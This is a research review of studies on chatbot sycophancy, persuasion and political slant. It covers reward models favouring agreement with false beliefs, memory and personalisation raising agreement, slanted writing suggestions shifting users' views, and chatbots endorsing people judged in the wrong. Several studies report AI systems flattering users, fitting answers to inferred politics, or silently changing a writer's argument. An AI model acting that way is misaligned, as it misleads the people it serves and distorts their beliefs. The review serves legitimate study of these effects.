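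The paper conjectures that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, because that person is likely to believe any mistake the message contains. If so, training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings should encourage sycophancy more than training on the choices of Meta's annotators, who often judged replies in other people's conversations. The paper doesn't test this conjecture. Experiments on advice, and ratings of real Claude conversations, provide more direct evidence of whether users favour agreement.

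The researchers tested whether existing reward models score agreement with false beliefs above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates, as Chai did, made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the others. The 30–40% isn't an estimate for everyday conversations, because every prompt contained an error and the researchers had instructed a model to produce both kinds of reply.

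### A penalty for agreeing with errors

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)$$

The paper proves that, of all the ways to meet this condition, this one changes the results of ordinary training the least. In the business-plan example, if the user's confidence in the plan is treated as the false belief, a 60% weight on feedback requires a penalty of 0.08. This makes the two rewards equal and returns the agreeable reply to 20%.

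With a 30% weight on feedback, the penalty is zero because training has already reduced agreement from 20% to 9%, so the method would do nothing about the rise from 3% to 9%. It only guarantees that the trained model is no more sycophantic than the original, which is a weak guarantee if the original was sycophantic. A company could choose a larger penalty, but the chatbot might then contradict true beliefs that it misjudges as false.

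The paper doesn't test this exact correction. It cites an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting the best of several replies. Any such method needs a program that can recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it. People often imply their beliefs, and a reply can endorse one just by leaving something out, so the program would make mistakes that a chatbot could learn to exploit during training. The program would also miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because a chatbot can encourage someone's anger at a friend without endorsing any statement that a program could mark as false.

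## Ordinary answers, and answers fitted to the user

A chatbot can change what people believe without flattering them or endorsing anything false. Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want practical help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of users' political messages, on topics including taxes, courts and public services. Someone who asks how a tax works isn't looking for agreement, but the chatbot still has to leave out most of what is known about the tax.

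### How a helpful answer can move a belief

In a constructed example, a parent asks whether starting school later improves grades. There are 12 equally good studies, of which six found an improvement and six found none. The parent starts at even odds, and treats each positive study as doubling the odds that a later start helps and each negative one as halving them. After an answer that cites $p$ positive and $n$ negative studies, the parent's odds are

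$$2^{\,p-n} \text{ to } 1$$

An answer that cites all 12 studies leaves the parent at 50%. An answer that cites three positive studies and one negative moves the parent to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A longer answer with the same slant, citing six positive and two negative, moves the parent to 16 to 1, or 94%. Every citation is accurate, and the parent's only mistake is to treat the cited studies as a fair sample. Extra detail makes a slanted answer more persuasive but doesn't change the effect of a balanced one.

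The slant may come from the training text, the habits of the people who rated replies, or the question, without anyone choosing it. Asking why magnesium helps invites reasons to think it does, which is why the reply described at the start of the report left out the coffee.

Framing can matter even when the facts are the same. The chatbot could write that half of the studies found better grades, or that half found no benefit. The parent can also judge how far to trust the answer by its tone, such as whether the chatbot writes "may improve grades" or "improves grades". This is useful only if the chatbot sounds surer when it is more likely to be right. Sources and statistics can also make an answer look expert to a reader who never checks them.

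### Detail and confidence

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of detail and confidence in AI responses separately. Each of the 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from Reddit. They rated each statement from 0 to 100, read a response that a language model had written in advance, and rated the statement again. They couldn't choose 50, so they had to take a side.

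Short responses had one source and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Both kinds came in hedged, neutral and emphatic tones. The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants didn't know this. It supported the participant's side half the time on opinions.

| Change after reading the response | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
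| Already agreed with the AI and grew firmer | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed but grew less sure | 9.0% |
| Did not move | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

These are shares of judgements, not of people, so one participant could appear in every row. People could switch to the AI's side only if they disagreed with it, which they did in about 43% of judgements. By a rough calculation, they switched in nearly half of those.

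The total amount of influence is uncertain because the experiment had no control group without AI and, as the last row shows, not all movement came from following the AI. Some of that other movement came from participants misreading the AI's position, since the figure falls to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues use the position participants thought the AI had taken. The comparisons between tones and levels of detail are more reliable, because every participant saw all the versions and any change caused merely by rating twice should affect each version equally.

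Hedged responses moved participants an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2 and neutral ones 15.6. Compared with a short, hedged response, adding detail or removing the hedges each roughly doubled the odds of switching sides, while emphatic wording didn't significantly raise them. Wu and colleagues used the neutral tone because it was the language model's default, and it was the most persuasive of the three even though they hadn't asked for a persuasive tone.

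Their regression puts the effect of extra detail at 3.7 points. (The paper prints the same average movement, 11.6 points, for short and detailed responses. This looks like a misprint, since its other averages imply about 14.7 for the detailed ones.)

On factual claims, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, which means much of the influence on those claims was learning. On opinions, agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, even though the researchers had chosen its side regardless of the merits. That is more troubling, but the researchers designed the comments on opinions to argue for one side, which a default assistant might not do. Participants also couldn't ask questions, and nobody checked whether the new ratings lasted.

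### Whether informative answers persuade

Detail also seems to help chatbots that are trying to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims a model made in political conversations and related the count to participants' attitudes afterwards. They assigned the model's instructions at random, so differences in attitudes between instructions don't reflect who was talking to it. But an instruction that produces more claims may also change the tone or quality of the argument.

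*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the AI became only as persuasive as the human experts when researchers limited how much information it could deliver. Humans who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the advantage of making many such claims isn't limited to AI.

In both studies the model was trying to persuade, so it had reason to pick claims that supported one side. In the school example, a dense answer moves the parent away from 50% only if the selection is slanted. But a parent who had reached 94% after reading about six positive studies and two negative ones would rightly fall back to 50% on hearing about the other four negative studies. Informative answers probably persuade, but we can't tell from the number of claims whether they bring the reader closer to what the evidence supports.

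One way to find out is to measure what people learn. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better after using it, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. This is their own impression, and people who liked AI or used chatbots often reported larger gains. The study also didn't compare the chatbot with a web search, so the users might have learned as much by looking up the parties themselves. That comparison requires randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a search engine and then testing them on true and false statements.

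*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures people's political knowledge and their confidence in their own understanding. It concludes that how the chatbot explained things mattered less than users' engagement and political efficacy, which is roughly their sense that they can understand and affect politics.

### Trust in an assistant that is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens when the information is false. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers described the model to participants as "an advisor" who "may not always be correct" and urged them to think critically, but didn't tell them that the advisor was an AI or that it had been assigned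 an answer to defend.

The clearest test is the third experiment, with 420 students. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that students had been 95% sure of on average. The table shows how many of them adopted the false answer.

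| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

A record of helpfulness made people much more likely to accept a false answer if feedback had confirmed that record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% is well within chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants who were unsure about a question likewise adopted the assistant's answer about 90% of the time, regardless of its record or whether the answer was true.

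Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so the influence was intentional, and the results don't measure how often a default assistant misleads people. They do show how people treat an error that comes with a fluent argument. Another part of the third experiment is closer to an ordinary mistake. Instead of having a conversation, participants saw a single line, labelled as coming from an AI, that gave an answer with no reasons. Without feedback, 16% to 19% still gave up their correct answer, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

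Participants noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of that experiment, among people who disagreed with the assistant and got no feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting its false answers didn't make them more cautious at the end. Even feedback had a limited effect when people were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, 61% of participants who had just seen the assistant fail four times still took its advice in the last conversation, though they later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

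Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, only partly supports this. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any record, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. In the last, an assistant with a helpful record persuaded 90%, which is not a significant rise. But more of the answers the assistant defended in the first conversation were true, and true answers were easier to defend. In a fairer comparison that the researchers hadn't planned, a helpful record raised the share persuaded from 74% to 90%.

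People who use chatbots at home get feedback on only some answers. They find out whether code runs, but may never learn whether an account of a historical dispute was right. If the trust they develop from answers they can check carries over to answers they can't, a usually accurate assistant could be especially persuasive when it gets something uncheckable wrong. The experiments didn't test this, since participants got feedback after every question or not at all. The students in the first three experiments also had no financial incentive to be right.

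### Answers fitted to inferred politics

The answers discussed so far could have gone to anyone, but in context-adaptive generation the facts and framing may depend on who is asking. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) information about two invented users. One put gun rights before gun control, opposed abortion and diversity programmes, and worried about vaccination, while the other held the opposite views. Neither user named a political party. The researchers entered these views either as custom instructions, which users write to apply to every chat, or through conversations that ChatGPT summarised in its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and put the same questions to an account with no such information.

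The next table compares answers given under custom instructions.

| Question | User with Republican views | User with Democratic views |
|---|---|---|
| Three ways to improve America | School choice; border barriers and merit-based immigration; term limits and less regulation | School funding; automatic voter registration and an end to gerrymandering; clean energy |
| Three biggest problems in the world | Conflict between states; economic inequality; technological disruption and misinformation | Climate change; global inequality; authoritarianism |
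| Should voter registration be necessary? | Yes, to verify who is eligible | Yes, but with more on inclusion and on problems with the present system |
| How does climate change affect the world? | Environmental, economic and social effects | The same, plus biodiversity loss and political tensions |

Some differences are only in the wording. When ChatGPT used its memory, for example, it wrote of "refugees" to one user and "displacement" to the other. The answers on voter registration reach the same conclusion but differ in what they include, since only one mentions the system's problems. The proposals for America differ in substance, because two people who asked the same question received different policies.

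Karadal and Keküllüoğlu avoided questions with a single right answer and didn't check the answers for accuracy, so their results don't show that ChatGPT gives Republicans and Democrats different facts. The answers on climate change suggest that it may adapt less to the user when the question is scientific. ChatGPT also argued against the Republican user's views on diversity programmes and vaccination, and saved those views to memory only after a direct command.

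Chance explains some of the variation, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The two sets of answers for the Republican user, one from custom instructions and one from memory, had an average similarity of 0.23, while answers to the two opposed users scored 0.24. Word overlap therefore gives little evidence of political tailoring. Most questions were also asked only once per condition, so there is no measure of how much answers would vary under identical conditions.

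The content of the answers is more convincing evidence that they were fitted to the user. When the Republican user asked how to improve the world, the answer under custom instructions recommended church programmes and secure borders, which is unlikely to be an accident. The account without information got answers most similar to the Democratic user's, with a score of 0.32. That fits earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left, though the gap is small.

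### Memory and long conversations

Real people's views are harder to infer than those of invented users with four blunt opinions. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, during which each student sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then generated new answers with this history, with a short user profile drawn from it, or with neither.

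In a test of five models on requests for personal advice, a profile increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full history but didn't change significantly with a profile. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, didn't change significantly with either, so memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

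Not all of the increase comes from information about the user, because some models apparently become more agreeable after any conversation. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after an artificial conversation that contained nothing about the user.

For political explanations, the students rated how far each answer reflected their own views. The history made a difference only when the model had inferred those views at least roughly correctly, and it then raised the ratings by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. These ratings are better evidence than a comparison of word counts because the students could recognise their own opinions in the answers.

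*Recalling Too Well* (2026) extends the finding to questions with correct answers. It tests five models with three memory systems and finds that these systems push models away from the correct answer and towards agreeing with the user more than the plain chat history does. Much of the increase comes from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. This may be because the notes leave out the user's doubts. "I think the magnesium may be helping" could become "takes magnesium for sleep", and the chatbot would then answer as if the magnesium helps.

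All of these tests measure what the chatbot writes, but none measures whether a conservative who gets a conservative answer becomes more conservative. An answer that starts from the user's values might reinforce their views, or it might get them to consider a fact they would have dismissed if it were worded differently. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get fitted or unfitted answers and measure their views before and after.

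Fitting answers to people also has benefits. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, training favours directness for everyone. She accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles, entrench people's values and make manipulation easier, but thinks fixed limits can keep these risks manageable.

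Karadal and Keküllüoğlu would instead turn personalisation off whenever someone asks for information. They suggest generating several answers and using what most of them have in common. This would remove much of the random variation and the tailoring, but not a slant that all the answers share. If the default leans left, every user would get left-leaning answers. A chatbot could also adapt its vocabulary and level of detail to the reader while giving everyone the same facts, although a shorter answer has to leave some out.

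## Writing assistants that suggest what to say

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. When a suggestion is slanted, the slant goes into text that people write under their own name, whereas someone who reads a slanted answer can reject it before repeating it. Researchers have tested whether these suggestions change what users believe as well as what they write.

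### Finishing sentences about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for a moment. It was based on GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT. Participants could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

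For some participants, the researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for the others, that it is bad. GPT-3, the model behind the assistant, tended to drift towards the writer's own opinion, so the researchers also inserted a reminder of the assigned side just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported that side.

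A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. In posts written without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% argued that it is bad. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue the assistant's side, whether that side was for or against social media.

Their answers to a survey later in the same session also shifted. Among participants with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the opposite direction, so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain both shifts.

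Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who didn't, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. The division into these two groups is approximate, because the researchers asked about people's prior views only after the task, when the assistant had already affected their answers. The main comparison doesn't have this problem because it relies on random assignment, but it covers a single topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

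### Political issues and warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including members of the earlier team, extended the work to more divisive questions in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people took part, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. When one participant began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal.

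In the second experiment, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't shift. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,097 participants, whose attitudes the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. This let them measure change directly instead of relying on what people remembered believing.

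Telling participants about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce its effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because such warnings can protect people against misinformation. One possible reason is that a warning about misinformation gives people a claim to doubt, while every point a slanted assistant suggests may be true. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had a similar result for conversations with a chatbot. Democrats and Republicans moved towards the side researchers assigned to the chatbot, and those who recognised its bias moved no less. That evidence is weaker, since people who notice bias may differ from those who don't.

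The researchers chose the slant in all these experiments, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made theirs strong. The results show how a slant that users mostly overlook would affect them, but not whether any product has one.

### How suggestions could change a belief

Some participants may have accepted text just to finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good). Posts written in under 160 seconds were 0.38 points further toward the assistant's side than the control group's, compared with 0.20 for posts that took four to six minutes. Haste seems to explain part of the effect on the text, although people who rush may also care less about the topic. It doesn't explain the survey answers, because choosing the assistant's side there saves no time. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

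People may also have learned something from the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the shift, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving there gradually. But a suggestion could appear before that sentence was finished, and one good argument might have been enough to sway the writer.

People may also come to believe what they have written. According to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, so someone with no firm view might write a critical post and conclude that they are a critic. Jakesch and colleagues think this is plausible because the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so this is weak evidence. Separating the effect of writing from the effect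 of reading would require a group that read the same arguments without writing, but the study's control group saw no arguments from the assistant.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, propose that suggestions change how people come up with ideas. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, replaying each session and asking what the writer was thinking when a suggestion appeared. Many said they had stopped working out their own views and started checking whether they agreed with the suggestion. If they did, or found nothing wrong with it, they often kept it and added an example from their own life. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so it still set their topic.

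The interviewees felt in control because they could always refuse or edit the assistant's text, but they couldn't choose which ideas it offered. Suppose a writer agrees with five points in favour of social media and five against, and would normally pick five of the ten at random for a post. The post would contain 2.5 criticisms on average. Now suppose an assistant suggests two of the criticisms and the writer accepts both, then picks the other three points at random from the remaining eight. The average rises to about 3.1 criticisms, even though the writer agrees with every point in the post.

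Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they used much of the saved time to read suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in a participant's post by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in the text they wrote themselves by 1.65.

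These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the person had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would have received suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows that people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. The analysis traces topics into the posts but not into the survey answers, so it supports only the first half of the explanation. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work isn't strictly causal.

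### Whether ordinary models have a slant

These results matter in everyday use only if an assistant has a slant that nobody told it to take. Many studies report one. *MillStone* (2025) summarises several that gave models multiple-choice political quizzes and found a broadly centre-left lean by American standards, but notes that answers depend heavily on how researchers word the prompt. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many such studies have poor methods, but argues that the bias is real because so many papers agree. That argument is weaker than it looks, because studies with the same flaw can all be wrong in the same direction.

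*IssueBench* (2025) moved closer to ordinary use by asking models to write texts. Its prompts inserted political issues into templates from real chat logs. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) argues that templates can create part of the slant they are used to measure. He compared templated prompts with prompts that a language model wrote to imitate real users. Human judges found the imitations about as realistic as real prompts, and more realistic than the templated ones.

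Chalkidis gave both sets to GPT 5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model released in March 2026. Three other language models rated the replies from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral and −2 and 2 each mean complete support for one side. The table shows how far the model leaned when a neutral user asked for writing help.

| Topic | Template prompts | Realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.56 towards urgency | 0.06 towards urgency |
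| Immigration | 0.46 towards more open policies | 0.00 |
| Israel–Palestine | 0.32 towards the Palestinian side | 0.00 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 1.36 towards Ukraine | 0.02 towards Ukraine |

Across six topics and three kinds of request, replies to neutral templates averaged 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for replies to the realistic prompts. Chalkidis attributes the difference to the phrases inserted into the templates. One such phrase, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", already suggests that the invasion was wrong, so the model was partly answering a leading question.

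A reply that leans slightly to one side can still score near zero, because the raters' scale had no step between neutral and about 75% support for one side. A reply with six points for one side and four for the other could easily count as neutral. Still, such a reply is far more balanced than the assistant's suggestions in the 2023 experiment, which were overwhelmingly one-sided.

The model's lean was clearer when users asked it to argue for a side. With realistic prompts, texts on the urgency of climate change scored 1.98 out of 2, while texts for the opposite side scored 1.00. On immigration, texts for more open policies scored 1.82 and texts for restrictions scored 0.85. Chalkidis instructed the model that wrote the prompts to make both sides equally strong, but if it failed, the difference could come from the prompts. *IssueBench* found a similar pattern in older models, which were harder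 to steer away from a position the more strongly they favored it by default. A user who wants to argue for restrictions may therefore unknowingly get a weaker draft than someone arguing for the other side.

There is less evidence that a model's own lean changes users' opinions. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that 18 models leaned towards Joe Biden, and that voters who discussed politics with a language model moved towards him. The lean was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models before that training. But the study covered only one American election, and the voters were having conversations, not writing with suggestions.

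### When the assistant changes the argument

An assistant can change what a text argues even when it hasn't been assigned a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among those who relied on it heavily than among people without access. However, the heavy users chose to rely on it, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. A language model also classified the essays.

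The same researchers had three models edit essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. A writer who missed this would publish a claim they didn't believe, but their own opinion might not have changed.

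### What readers conclude about the writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect readers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from one of these inputs. The participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

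More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did. Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. These ratings measure readers' impressions, not whether the writers' own views had changed. Not every difference necessarily misrepresents the writer, since some writers may hold stronger views than they manage to express. Of the writers who preferred the AI's paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better.

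The two studies seem to conflict, since assistance made writers look more extreme in one and made essays more neutral in the other. The difference may come from what the model was given. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's position, which it could then argue more forcefully. Heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues could give the model only the question, and without a position to argue, it may have written a balanced essay.

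The assisted paragraphs also affected what readers believed. In a later experiment with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale towards the position argued than the writers' own paragraphs did. This effect was 2.87 points for the paragraphs where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and undetectable for those where it had changed them least. But the AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak, so weaker human paragraphs may explain part of the gap between these two results.

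Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect didn't make them edit more or choose the AI's paragraph less often. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect either. Röttger and colleagues had more success when the model wrote several candidates and a reward model picked the one closest to the writer's apparent position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Writers had liked how confident and clear the usual AI versions made them seem, and the selected paragraphs did this less. Training an assistant on users' preferences would therefore tend to undo the correction.

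## Experiments on advice from agreeable chatbots

People who ask a chatbot for advice often already lean towards one answer. They may be inclined to put their savings in shares, or not to apologise to a sister after a quarrel. If the chatbot agrees with them, they might end the conversation more certain than they were at the start.

The results of two large studies seem to conflict on whether agreeable chatbots reinforce users' initial views. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people felt more in the right about a quarrel after talking to an approving chatbot than after talking to a disapproving one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning on a range of economic decisions.

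### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with human advisers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each answered by a professional columnist or in a popular Reddit comment. A language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. Of the human replies that took a clear position, 39% endorsed the action or plan.

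The researchers report the models' rate as 48% higher than the human rate on these requests and 49% higher overall, but don't specify whether they mean percentages or percentage points. A relative increase of 48% would raise the human rate of 39% to 58%, while an increase of 48 points would raise it to 87%. The numbers are almost certainly percentage points, because the researchers' figure also labels each model with its difference from the human rate for a set of posts where that rate was 0%, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did on requests for advice.

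The posts with a human rate of 0% came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The human reply explained that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

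The 0% results from how the researchers chose the posts, and any second group of judges would probably find some of the writers not at fault. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding holds when they use paid raters' judgements instead. They also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%.

The rates for advice and harmful actions leave out replies that were neutral or only implied approval. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a clear position, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all its replies. In the preprint's analysis of all replies, most models still endorse users more often than humans do, but Qwen and one of the Mistral models don't.

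### Feeling right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

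The table shows how much the approving version changed people's ratings compared with the disapproving one. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and "making amends" combines apologising, improving the situation and changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
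| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their letters, compared with 50% for those who had read an approving one. Neither warm wording nor labelling the reply as AI-written made a significant difference to how right people felt, although they trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

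The approving chatbot may have narrowed what people thought about. In the live chats, it mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving chatbot mentioned it much more often. A user could therefore become more certain without having read anything false, as in the magnesium example.

These experiments can't show whether approval made people surer than they would have been without a chatbot. Participants rated themselves only after the conversation, and there was no comparison group that used a neutral chatbot or no chatbot at all. In the live chats, the reported percentages imply average ratings of about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If people who hadn't chatted would have given a 5.0, approval would have added 0.2 points and disapproval would have taken away 0.8. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version,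 and say that people often read neutral replies as approval.

The researchers also didn't test a default assistant on people, but they did check how one would have replied. According to the preprint, GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions continued the same conversations and endorsed users about as often as the approving chatbot did. The approving chatbot is therefore a reasonable stand-in for ordinary ones, at least in how often it endorsed people.

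### Thirty decisions and a group with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot. In March 2026 they gave each of about 1,500 Americans ten decision tasks from a set of 30 that economists often study. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and the stock market, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could affect real payments.

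Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then chose immediately, and in others they first chatted with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The baseline chatbot used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and was told to be friendly and brief but wasn't told to agree, which makes it close to a default assistant. A more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

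To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up, such as that a paid task would be boring. A language model recorded which of these arguments each chatbot raised. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. In all 30 tasks, the chatbot also agreed with users more than it disagreed.

The researchers then measured polarisation as the gap

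$$G = \bar{c}_{\text{up}} - \bar{c}_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{up}}$ is the average final choice of people who had leaned towards the higher option, such as sending more money, and $\bar{c}_{\text{down}}$ is the average for those who had leaned towards the lower one. If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap between these averages grows. The next table gives the results in standard deviations.

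| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning up | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Effect on people leaning down | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on these tasks, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

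The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the narrowing was significant at the 10% level. The gap widened significantly at that level in only one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee, and one such result in 30 tests could easily be chance.

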